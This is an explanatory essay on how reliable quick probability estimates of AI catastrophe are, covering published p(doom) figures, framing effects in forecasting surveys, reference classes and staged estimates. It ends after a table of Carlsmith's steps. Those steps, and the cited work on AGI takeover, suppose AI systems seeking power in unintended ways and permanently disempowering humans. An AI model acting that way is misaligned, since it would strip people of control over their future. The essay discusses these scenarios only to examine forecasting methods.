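# How reliable are back-of-envelope probability estimates in AI strategy arguments?

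## What these estimates are and what they are used for

A back-of-envelope estimate is a quick calculation from a few rough guesses, usually multiplied together. It is also called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to work out unfamiliar quantities this way. In arguments about artificial intelligence, the quantity is often the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, or that a project, law or grant prevents one. Funders, legislators and people choosing a career all encounter such numbers. Hardly any of them are based on a count of past cases, so it is fair to ask how reliable they are.

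One much-repeated estimate dates from September 2026, when Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic. The team studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger gave the estimate on X in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and the argument reached Congress (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a December speech, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie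 Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). How good a reason that is depends a great deal on the number, because most people would make large sacrifices to reduce a 10% risk, but a ban would need some other justification if the risk were one in a million.

### What a stated probability means

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Someone with a 10% degree of belief in an event finds it exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls. The oldest meaning of probability is a frequency, such as a fair die showing a three in about one roll out of six. That meaning doesn't apply to human extinction, which can happen only once, so there are no repeated cases to count.

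*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist in The Conversation, describes degrees of belief more loosely, as a ranking of outcomes from less to more likely. A ranking is too weak for the way people use degrees of belief in AI strategy. Arithmetic such as multiplying a degree of belief by a number of lives makes sense only if its size is meaningful, as well as its rank.

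A probability can be written as a percentage or as odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds are useful near 0% and 100%, where large differences in odds look small as percentages. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of doom as 99.99%. That looks close to 99%, but 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1 and 99% is odds of 99 to 1, about a hundredfold difference. People usually compare small probabilities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. One order of magnitude separates 10% from 1%, and five separate 10% from one in a million.

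None of this helps if the event is vague. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that experts often made predictions too loose for anyone to check. His remedy, as Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. The best-known figures about AI meet that standard unevenly:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance in September 2025 that things go "really, really badly", in reply to a question about "p(doom)", the common shorthand for the probability of catastrophe from AI. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records no deadline, and the phrase could cover a good deal short of extinction.
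- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report.
- Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, as Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reported.

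Huang and Hubinger could both be right, despite sounding opposed, because a risk close to zero until 2030 is compatible with one above 10% by 2036. Hinton's position shifts with the occasion. On the BBC a month before the Guardian interview, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He also said the danger was perhaps ten years away or less, whereas he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026).

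Deadlines can also change when people repeat a figure. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by 2030. The Chinese account of the BBC interview keeps the ten years but credits the figure to Coxon.

### Best guesses, ranges and base rates

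Most of these people give a single number as their best guess. Readers usually interpret it as the median, the value that the person thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A range also shows how unsure the person is. For instance, a 90% range should contain the true value nine times in ten.

When a quantity could vary by orders of magnitude, its median and mean can differ greatly. Suppose a funder thinks that a project's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 3.7%, because the highest value contributes almost all of the sum. Across many projects like this one, about 3.7% would succeed, so a funder who counts expected successes needs the mean. A report that gives only "about 1%" omits the 10% possibility, which matters most for the decision.

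Where past cases exist, the natural starting point is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. The cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class. In 2022, for example, Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike on Earth in the next century, and got about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, had put extinction by asteroid at 1 in 1 million. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* compares the two estimates, which differ by a factor of 300 even though past impacts have left craters that can be counted. AI has no agreed reference class. Hinton says the risk is so hard to estimate because people have never before faced a technology that might soon be more intelligent than they are.

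### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about one in six of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be calibrated but useless, so researchers also use scores that reward telling rainy days from dry ones.

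The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For events that happen one time in five, a forecaster who always says 20% averages 0.16, while one who rounds down to 0% averages 0.20.

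The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is again better. The 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. This score also rewards honesty, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. If two people give some disaster a 1% and a 0.1% chance and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Someone who said 0%, as Huang did, would get a Brier score of only 1 but an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success could offset.

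Neither score is much use for judging a forecast of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to calculate the score. If it does not, the outcome does little to show which forecast was better. Ten years without extinction are only 1.1 times as likely under a 1% forecast over that period as under a 10% forecast (0.99 divided by 0.90). The practical substitute is to score people on other questions and hope that their skill carries over. Harford describes a version in which AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters, starting at a loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people will be able to observe whether those happen.

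### Three kinds of estimate

#### A direct guess at a risk

Ord's figures are the standard example. He estimated the chance, over the next 100 years, of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover, so his estimate covers more outcomes than Hubinger's.

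| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

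Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude," he wrote, and each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA (2020) found even this surprisingly confident, and thought that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might still be warranted after a decade of study.

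MichaelA also noticed that Ord never says what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that pursue their own goals against their operators' wishes, or it might include obedient systems that make a terrible mistake or serve a tyrant. If the 1 in 10 covers only some of these, Ord's total for AI should be higher than that widely quoted figure. More careful estimation cannot remove this kind of doubt, because the event being estimated is not clearly defined.

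#### A staged estimate

In a staged estimate, the author splits the path to an event into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. If the first of two steps has a 50% chance, and the second has a 20% chance once the first has happened, the event has a 10% chance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this form. Unlike a direct guess, a staged estimate lets a critic point to the step that seems wrong.

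#### An estimate of how much an action changes the risk

Someone deciding where to give money or time needs to know what difference the gift would make, which depends on more than the size of the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) mentions such a calculation when explaining why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

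The arithmetic works only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. With a world population of a little over eight billion, that gives about eight million. If 0.1% meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer would be about 800,000, a tenth as large. Both readings are natural. The calculation also takes the 0.1% as given, although that is the hard part to know.

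An invented example shows how an author might try to work out such a figure. A funder is considering giving extra money to a project on one problem in AI safety and makes four guesses.

| Question | Guess | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI? | 3% | 3 in 100 |
| How much of that risk comes from the problem the project addresses? | 10% | 3 in 1,000 |
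| How likely is the project to solve the problem? | 1% | 3 in 100,000 |
| How much of that success would be owed to the extra funding? | 10% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The last factor accounts for the chance that the project would have succeeded without the additional money. A guess of 10% means that in nine out of ten cases where the project solves the problem, it would have done so anyway. The product is a difference between two probabilities, although it looks like the result of a staged estimate. The funding lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 in a million. For the eight billion people alive today, that comes to 24,000 lives in expectation, which would make a grant of a few million dollars look like a bargain. No one could observe a change that small in the risk, so the case for the grant rests entirely on the four guesses.

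### What people do with the numbers

People often make forecasts for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Harford lists small talk, attention and the forecaster's reputation among the usual motives, and he doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI.

Hinton openly uses his number as a warning. According to 凤凰网, he told the Guardian that he was not trying to predict anything, only to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that people would refuse to get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of overturning. Huang had complained that the figure has no basis in science or research. That is a fair criticism of a measurement, and Hinton more or less concedes it. A warning needs much less precision, since 5% or 30% would keep anyone out of the car just as well. The trouble starts when somebody else multiplies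 the 10% by something, because they are then using it as a measurement, whatever Hinton meant by it.

Even an accurate forecast can leave out what the person relying on it needs to know. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Its planners had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, although the company's sales depended on it. A government with a correct p(doom) could likewise know how much to worry but not what to regulate.

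Still, some choices do depend on rough numbers, which can be accurate enough for them. MichaelA asks whether Ord's table should change where people who care about the long-term future give their money and careers. The table puts the "other" human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopias, at 1 in 50, twenty times the figure for nuclear war. If Ord's first figure is too high and his second too low, each by the factor of three he allows for, the "other" risks are still a little over twice as likely as nuclear war. If the errors could be tenfold each way, as MichaelA suspects for topics like these, the order could reverse, in which case a donor who had moved money because of the table would have moved it in the wrong direction.

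## How people arrive at a number

Asking people about the same small risk in two different ways can change their answers by much more than a tenfold error would change the estimates in Ord's table. A striking example comes from a survey that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, organized a tournament on threats to humanity. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to change each other's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. The 80 specialists worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or existential risk in general. For comparison, the organizers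 asked 912 college graduates the same questions about extinction.

At first everyone answered in percentages, and the graduates' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The organizers then went back to the graduates and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time they also showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

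| Who answered, and how | Median for extinction by 2100, any cause | Median for extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the field, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and their estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, their first AI estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and their second implies about 270.

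The organizers changed both the format of the answer and the examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the result. The format could matter because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see odds like "1 in a million" in discussions of lotteries. To someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible, 1% may seem suitably small and 1 in 100 alarmingly large.

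The examples could affect people's answers by suggesting what sort of number to give. Both of the new medians are close to the 1 in 10 million for the future president. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further round in which his team removed the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger was not sure whether they were very bad at judging small probabilities or were using that number to mean "very low".

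A cleaner test would vary one thing at a time. Some people would see the lightning example as 0.0003% and answer in percentages, while others would see only common events, such as a die landing on five, and answer in the form "1 in X". There is already some reason to doubt that the percentage format alone explains the difference. The graduates' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, so they were able to give a tiny percentage when the deadline was near. Their median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher.

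### Whether experts would do the same

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied to critics that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's own participants. Most of the specialists had already formed a view of the risks, which left less room for the question's format to influence their answers. Superforecasters work with probabilities regularly and should be quicker to notice that 1% and 1 in 100 are the same. They also gave a median of 0.0001% for AI-caused extinction by 2030, which suggests that the percentage format did not confine them to numbers between 1 and 99. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups were also far more accurate than the graduates on near-term questions.

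This is a good argument that the effect is smaller, but a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still matter. Suppose the new format lowered the superforecasters' AI estimate by three orders of magnitude, from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the specialists' by four, from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The specialists would then have the lower estimate and could no longer be cited as the more worried group.

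Training in probability doesn't remove every distortion, either. In an experiment that Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta published in 1948, students treated small probabilities as larger than they were and large ones as smaller, and so did professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology. That distortion was far milder than the one in the graduates' answers, and the participants knew the odds, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that experts are not immune to distortion.

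When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" version on superforecasters or specialists, the two groups whose estimates people cite. It does not seem to have published such a test since, though one of its researchers wrote in November 2025 that a later survey included experiments on framing. The size of the effect in those two groups is still unknown.

The experiment also doesn't show which of the graduates' answers was better. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov has been studying that question using risks with known rates, such as death from a bee sting. If one way of asking brings people closer to the true rate, it may be the better way to ask about extinction too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that early results from a few hundred people suggested some methods produce more accurate answers, but he did not yet know whether that would hold up. Even if it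 does, a method that works for bee stings might not work for human extinction, which has never happened.

There may be no single true number behind both answers. Karger retold an exchange between a New York Times journalist and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the journalist pressed her on whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. Khan apparently had a firm attitude that the risk was on the low side, and had to find a number to fit it.

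### How far apart the answers were

Medians also don't show how much the forecasters in a group disagreed. Of the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, some answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

The 29 AI experts were closer together. Apart from two outliers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their estimates for extinction by 2030, however, covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general experts on existential risk agreed most, differing by one or two orders of magnitude for 2100, perhaps partly because people who find such risks far-fetched seldom make a career of studying them.

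A single extreme answer can stretch a range, so it helps to exclude the highest and lowest answers. Across all 163 participants, leaving out zeros, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th about 37%. Two forecasters picked at random could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

Seven of the 163 respondents gave AI-caused extinction a probability of exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Five superforecasters also gave zero to extinction from any cause by 2100, which would rule out even an asteroid impact. They probably meant that the risk was negligible. But zero is infinitely many orders of magnitude below any other answer, so anyone analyzing the data on that scale has to decide how to handle it.

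Dropping the forecasts of zero makes the group look more worried than it was. Another option is to replace each zero with a tiny number, as one analyst did by plotting them at 1 in a quadrillion, but then the apparent spread depends on the number chosen. The median avoids the problem because a zero simply counts as the lowest answer. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers, is the most sensitive to zeros because a single one makes the whole result zero. With the zeros left out, switching between the usual kinds of average changed the tournament's figure for yearly AI risk by a factor of about 22, which is far less than the difference between one forecaster and another.

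### The choice of reference class

AI has no agreed reference class, so a forecaster who wants to start from a base rate has to choose which class to use. In the working document *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) far beyond human ability. For each one, he collected rates of extinction or serious failure, converted them to a fifty-year risk and averaged them, giving less weight to the measures he trusted less.

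| AGI treated as a case of | Average chance of extinction over fifty years |
|---|---|
| A known threat to human survival, such as an asteroid or bioterrorism | about 1 in 19,000 |
| An AI system like those already in use | about 1 in 1,400 |
| A consumer product that might have a serious defect | about 1 in 44 |
| An invention that might have seemed threatening | about 1 in 25 |
| A new species far more capable than the others | about 1 in 15 |

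The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, even though the facts about AI are the same in every row. Someone who sees AGI as one more item on a list of alleged dangers will start near 1 in 19,000, while someone who compares it to the arrival of humans among the mammoths will start near 1 in 15.

People who agree on a reference class can still arrive at different numbers. One such class is threatening inventions, none of which has killed everyone. To estimate the chance that the next one will, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that starts as if half an extinction and half a survival had already occurred. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 6% for seven inventions and about 0.6% for 81. His results for this class range from 0.61% to 6.33%, partly because he counts both single inventions and whole categories of them. Decisions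 such as whether explosives count as one invention or a dozen can therefore change the estimate tenfold. The record contains no extinctions, so the estimate is above zero only because the formula assumes half of one at the start.

The species class is just as flexible. It includes the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached them and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds, with individual rates ranging from 0 to 67%.

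Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can always answer with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to get a high or low figure. He also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on comparable cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand.

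Their advice works best when the comparable cases are obvious, as with the cost of building a school. For AGI, choosing the class of comparable cases again relies on intuition. Across the classes he considers, Freitas-Groff gets starting points from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as fanciful, and that most of the classes do not support a better-than-even chance of doom. Both conclusions are modest enough for the evidence, though the first depends on taking seriously the less reassuring classes, including product recalls, which have little in common with extinction.

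### The wording of the question

Surveys of AI researchers avoid relying on one person's intuition, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a group that surveys people who publish at AI conferences, asked some of them in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

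An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the estimates for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) surprised even the people running the survey. Some gap is defensible, since a respondent might think a machine could do everything a priest does without being a priest. But few people who quote 2047 mention that the same survey also produced 2116.

Wording affects the answers about catastrophe as well. In the group's 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI systems, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, and chance may explain part of the gap.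 The more vivid description probably explains some of it too, since an event is easier to imagine when its cause is given.

Estimates also depend on whether people are given a year and asked for the probability that something happens by then, or given a probability and asked for the year. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, people consistently forecast later arrival dates when they were given the year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave each respondent one of the two versions, so the answers can be compared. It also told respondents that 0% means certainty that the event will never occur. A similar reminder might have turned some of the tournament's zeros into small positive numbers.

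### A share of votes reported as a probability

In one recent case the question was clear enough, but the people who wrote it misdescribed the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), started in June 2025, collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For one early question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

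The experts forecast what share of a panel would choose each scenario as the best match, but the institute announced the results as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. That expert would correctly answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance of being the best match.

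The two quantities are equal only in special cases. Someone might give a 51% chance to progress so dramatic that every panelist would vote "rapid", and a 49% chance to no progress at all. The average share of "rapid" votes this person expects is 51%, which equals the probability, but the most likely share is 100%. The question did not specify whether to report the average or the most likely share.

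The institute chose this odd design because the scenarios are broad descriptions with no objective measure to check them against. It planned to score the forecasts against the panel's own verdict in 2030 and reward the good ones. A coauthor of the report at first defended calling the results probabilities. After further criticism, the institute rewrote the passage by early December 2025 to give the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose each scenario. Readers cannot recover the experts' actual probabilities from these answers.

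Readers are unlikely to make the correction in their heads. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports an experiment by Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen based on the 2016 US election. They told people that Hillary Clinton was expected to receive 53% of the vote and asked for her chance of winning. The average guess was 62%, while the forecast's figure was 85%.

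A second weakness of the LEAP scenarios was that people interpreted them differently. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought this was already close to human-level AI, while some panelists thought the world had reached the slow scenario by 2025. People with such different interpretations can give the same number and mean different things by it.

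### Anchors, round numbers and signals

The graduates who picked the lowest number on the list were probably anchoring, which means staying close to whatever number one starts from, even if it carries no information. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) found that reported beliefs shifted with an uninformative default set by the question's design. This shift occurred in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations, and rewarding people for honest answers did not prevent it.

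In arguments about extinction, the starting number is often somebody else's estimate. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post, shows how this can happen. Its author had been telling people that the risk of extinction this century was about 10%, or 5–19%, and listed the sources:

- an informal survey from 2008 by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave 19% by 2100;
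- the Stern Review on climate change, which used 0.1% a year as an upper-bound modelling assumption, or 9.5% over a century;
- a 2018 Vox article that cited the Oxford survey and gave a range of 5% to 19%, with a lower end that the author of the post could not trace;
- a 2016 report that cited the survey and the Stern Review.

The four sources contain two independent numbers and a 5% figure of unknown origin. One of the two independent numbers, 0.1%, is an assumption that the Stern Review made because its model needed a value. In 2016 The Atlantic corrected an article that had presented this assumption as a scholarly estimate of the risk.

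The tournament's participants also had anchors, because the organizers gave them earlier expert estimates as background reading. Karger recalled a specialist who argued from Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that it was one philosopher's opinion. Over four months of debate, the AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, but the superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, away from the experts'. If people simply drifted towards the numbers around them, the two medians should have moved towards each other. Anchoring on other people's numbers probably matters most before someone has an opinion. After that, people seem to stay close to their own first number.

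Round numbers cause a different kind of error. Some people answer "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, and survey researchers call the resulting excess of 50% answers the fifty-fifty blip. Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested 1,202 people on the meaning of probability terms and found that the blip was smaller when the terms were given as numbers, or as words with numbers attached, than as words alone. This supports stating p(doom) as a number. But using numbers doesn't help much at the low end of the scale, where someone who thinks in whole percentages has to round a one-in-a-million probability to either 0% or 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

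Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that the probabilities people give in large national surveys, such as the US Health and Retirement Study, help to predict what happens despite the known biases. But people know a good deal about their own health and working lives, and the probabilities involved are seldom tiny.

Listeners also use a number to judge the speaker. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments in which the effect of numbers on a forecaster's credibility depended on the forecast and the outcome. Numbers helped when an event that the forecaster had called unlikely happened anyway. Words did better when the unlikely event did not happen, and the format made no difference for high probabilities. The second experiment also showed that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the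 probability, and that numbers did the reverse. Numbers therefore suit a forecaster who only wants to convey a probability. In public arguments about AI, though, listeners have learned to infer a recommendation from the number as well. They assume that a speaker who says 20% wants action and that one who says one in a million does not.

Skeptics often give no number. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has declined to give an exact figure, saying only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid. Gary Marcus, a well-known AI critic, has called extinction by AI "pretty unlikely". Any collection of published p(doom) figures therefore leaves out many of the people whose figures would be lowest.

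People who do publish a very low figure can expect disbelief. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, and commenters on the forum LessWrong were incredulous. In the 2022 tournament, at least one in ten superforecasters gave an even lower probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

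## Breaking a question into parts and multiplying the answers

People who have trouble judging a one-in-a-million risk may still be able to judge the things it depends on. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a new magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would reject 100 million as too high and 1,000 as too low, so they know more than they think. A forecaster can use that knowledge by guessing how many households there are, what share of them keep exotic animals and what share of those would subscribe.

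### When errors cancel

Suppose someone multiplies four guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of three. If all four are three times too high, the product is 81 times too high. If the errors are unrelated, some will usually offset others, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. This is because the errors add on a logarithmic scale, where the typical sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of their number. Four errors therefore typically add up to twice the size of one, which is a factor of 3², or 9.

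The product is still less reliable than any of its parts, because it is off by a factor of nine rather than three. Splitting the question makes sense only if a direct guess would be even worse. If someone's direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 30, splitting helps when the errors in the parts are unrelated, but hurts when the estimates are all too high or all too low.

In AI strategy, the errors in the separate guesses often lean in the same direction. A funder who likes a project tends to overrate both the importance of the problem and the chance of solving it. A missing factor is harder to spot, because the remaining guesses can all be right. In the invented grant calculation that gave 3 in a million, a funder who forgot to ask how much of the success was due to the extra money would have got 3 in 100,000. Forgotten factors are usually less than one, so leaving them out makes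 the answer too high.

### What people estimate better in parts

MacGregor and Armstrong tested the method on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned some to guess ten quantities directly and others to estimate the parts. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 1 is a perfect answer and 10 is ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | True answer | Error when guessed directly | Error when estimated in parts |
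|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
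| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for pants and shoes were small enough to be chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for the large quantities as about 20-fold, which they calculated by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the factors instead gives a median gain of about fourfold for the large quantities and a median loss of about 1.5-fold for the small ones.

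Splitting a question into parts can go wrong, as it did when people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants. Half of those who guessed directly gave answers between about 2,000 and 20,000. Among those who worked in parts, the middle half of answers ranged from 4,000 to 550,000. Their calculation used the US population, which they typically got wrong by a factor of two, and the parts were no easier to judge than the total.

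The two researchers also reanalyzed older experiments and found the same pattern. For six large, unfamiliar quantities from a 1988 study, splitting the question cut the median error from a factor of 99 to 3. For five smaller quantities that people already roughly agreed on, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the median error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. MacGregor's later overview, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends the method mainly for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

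Splitting a question into parts prevented wild errors but did not make people's answers precise. Only 9% of the answers built from parts were within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% of the direct guesses. The people who worked in parts had expected 33% of their answers to be that close.

These results may not apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, even though it is uncertain and may be extreme. MacGregor and Armstrong did expect people to overstate tiny numbers, such as the 1 in 100 million chance of dying from botulism in the next year, but they tested only amounts that someone could look up. Splitting a question also helped most when people knew the parts better than the whole. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance that society regains control after a disastrous AI failure as well as many people can estimate the US population.

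### The chain rule

Probabilities need an extra rule, because one event can change the chance of the next. For three events, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(C | A and B) is the probability of C once A and B have happened, which may be very different from the probability of C today.

If a trick coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 2, because a first head shows that the other nine tosses will also be heads. Someone who multiplied ten 50% chances together would get 1 in 1,024, which is too low by a factor of 512, even though 50% is the correct probability for each toss taken alone.

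### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Each figure in the table is the probability that a step happens by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

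| Step | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
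| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

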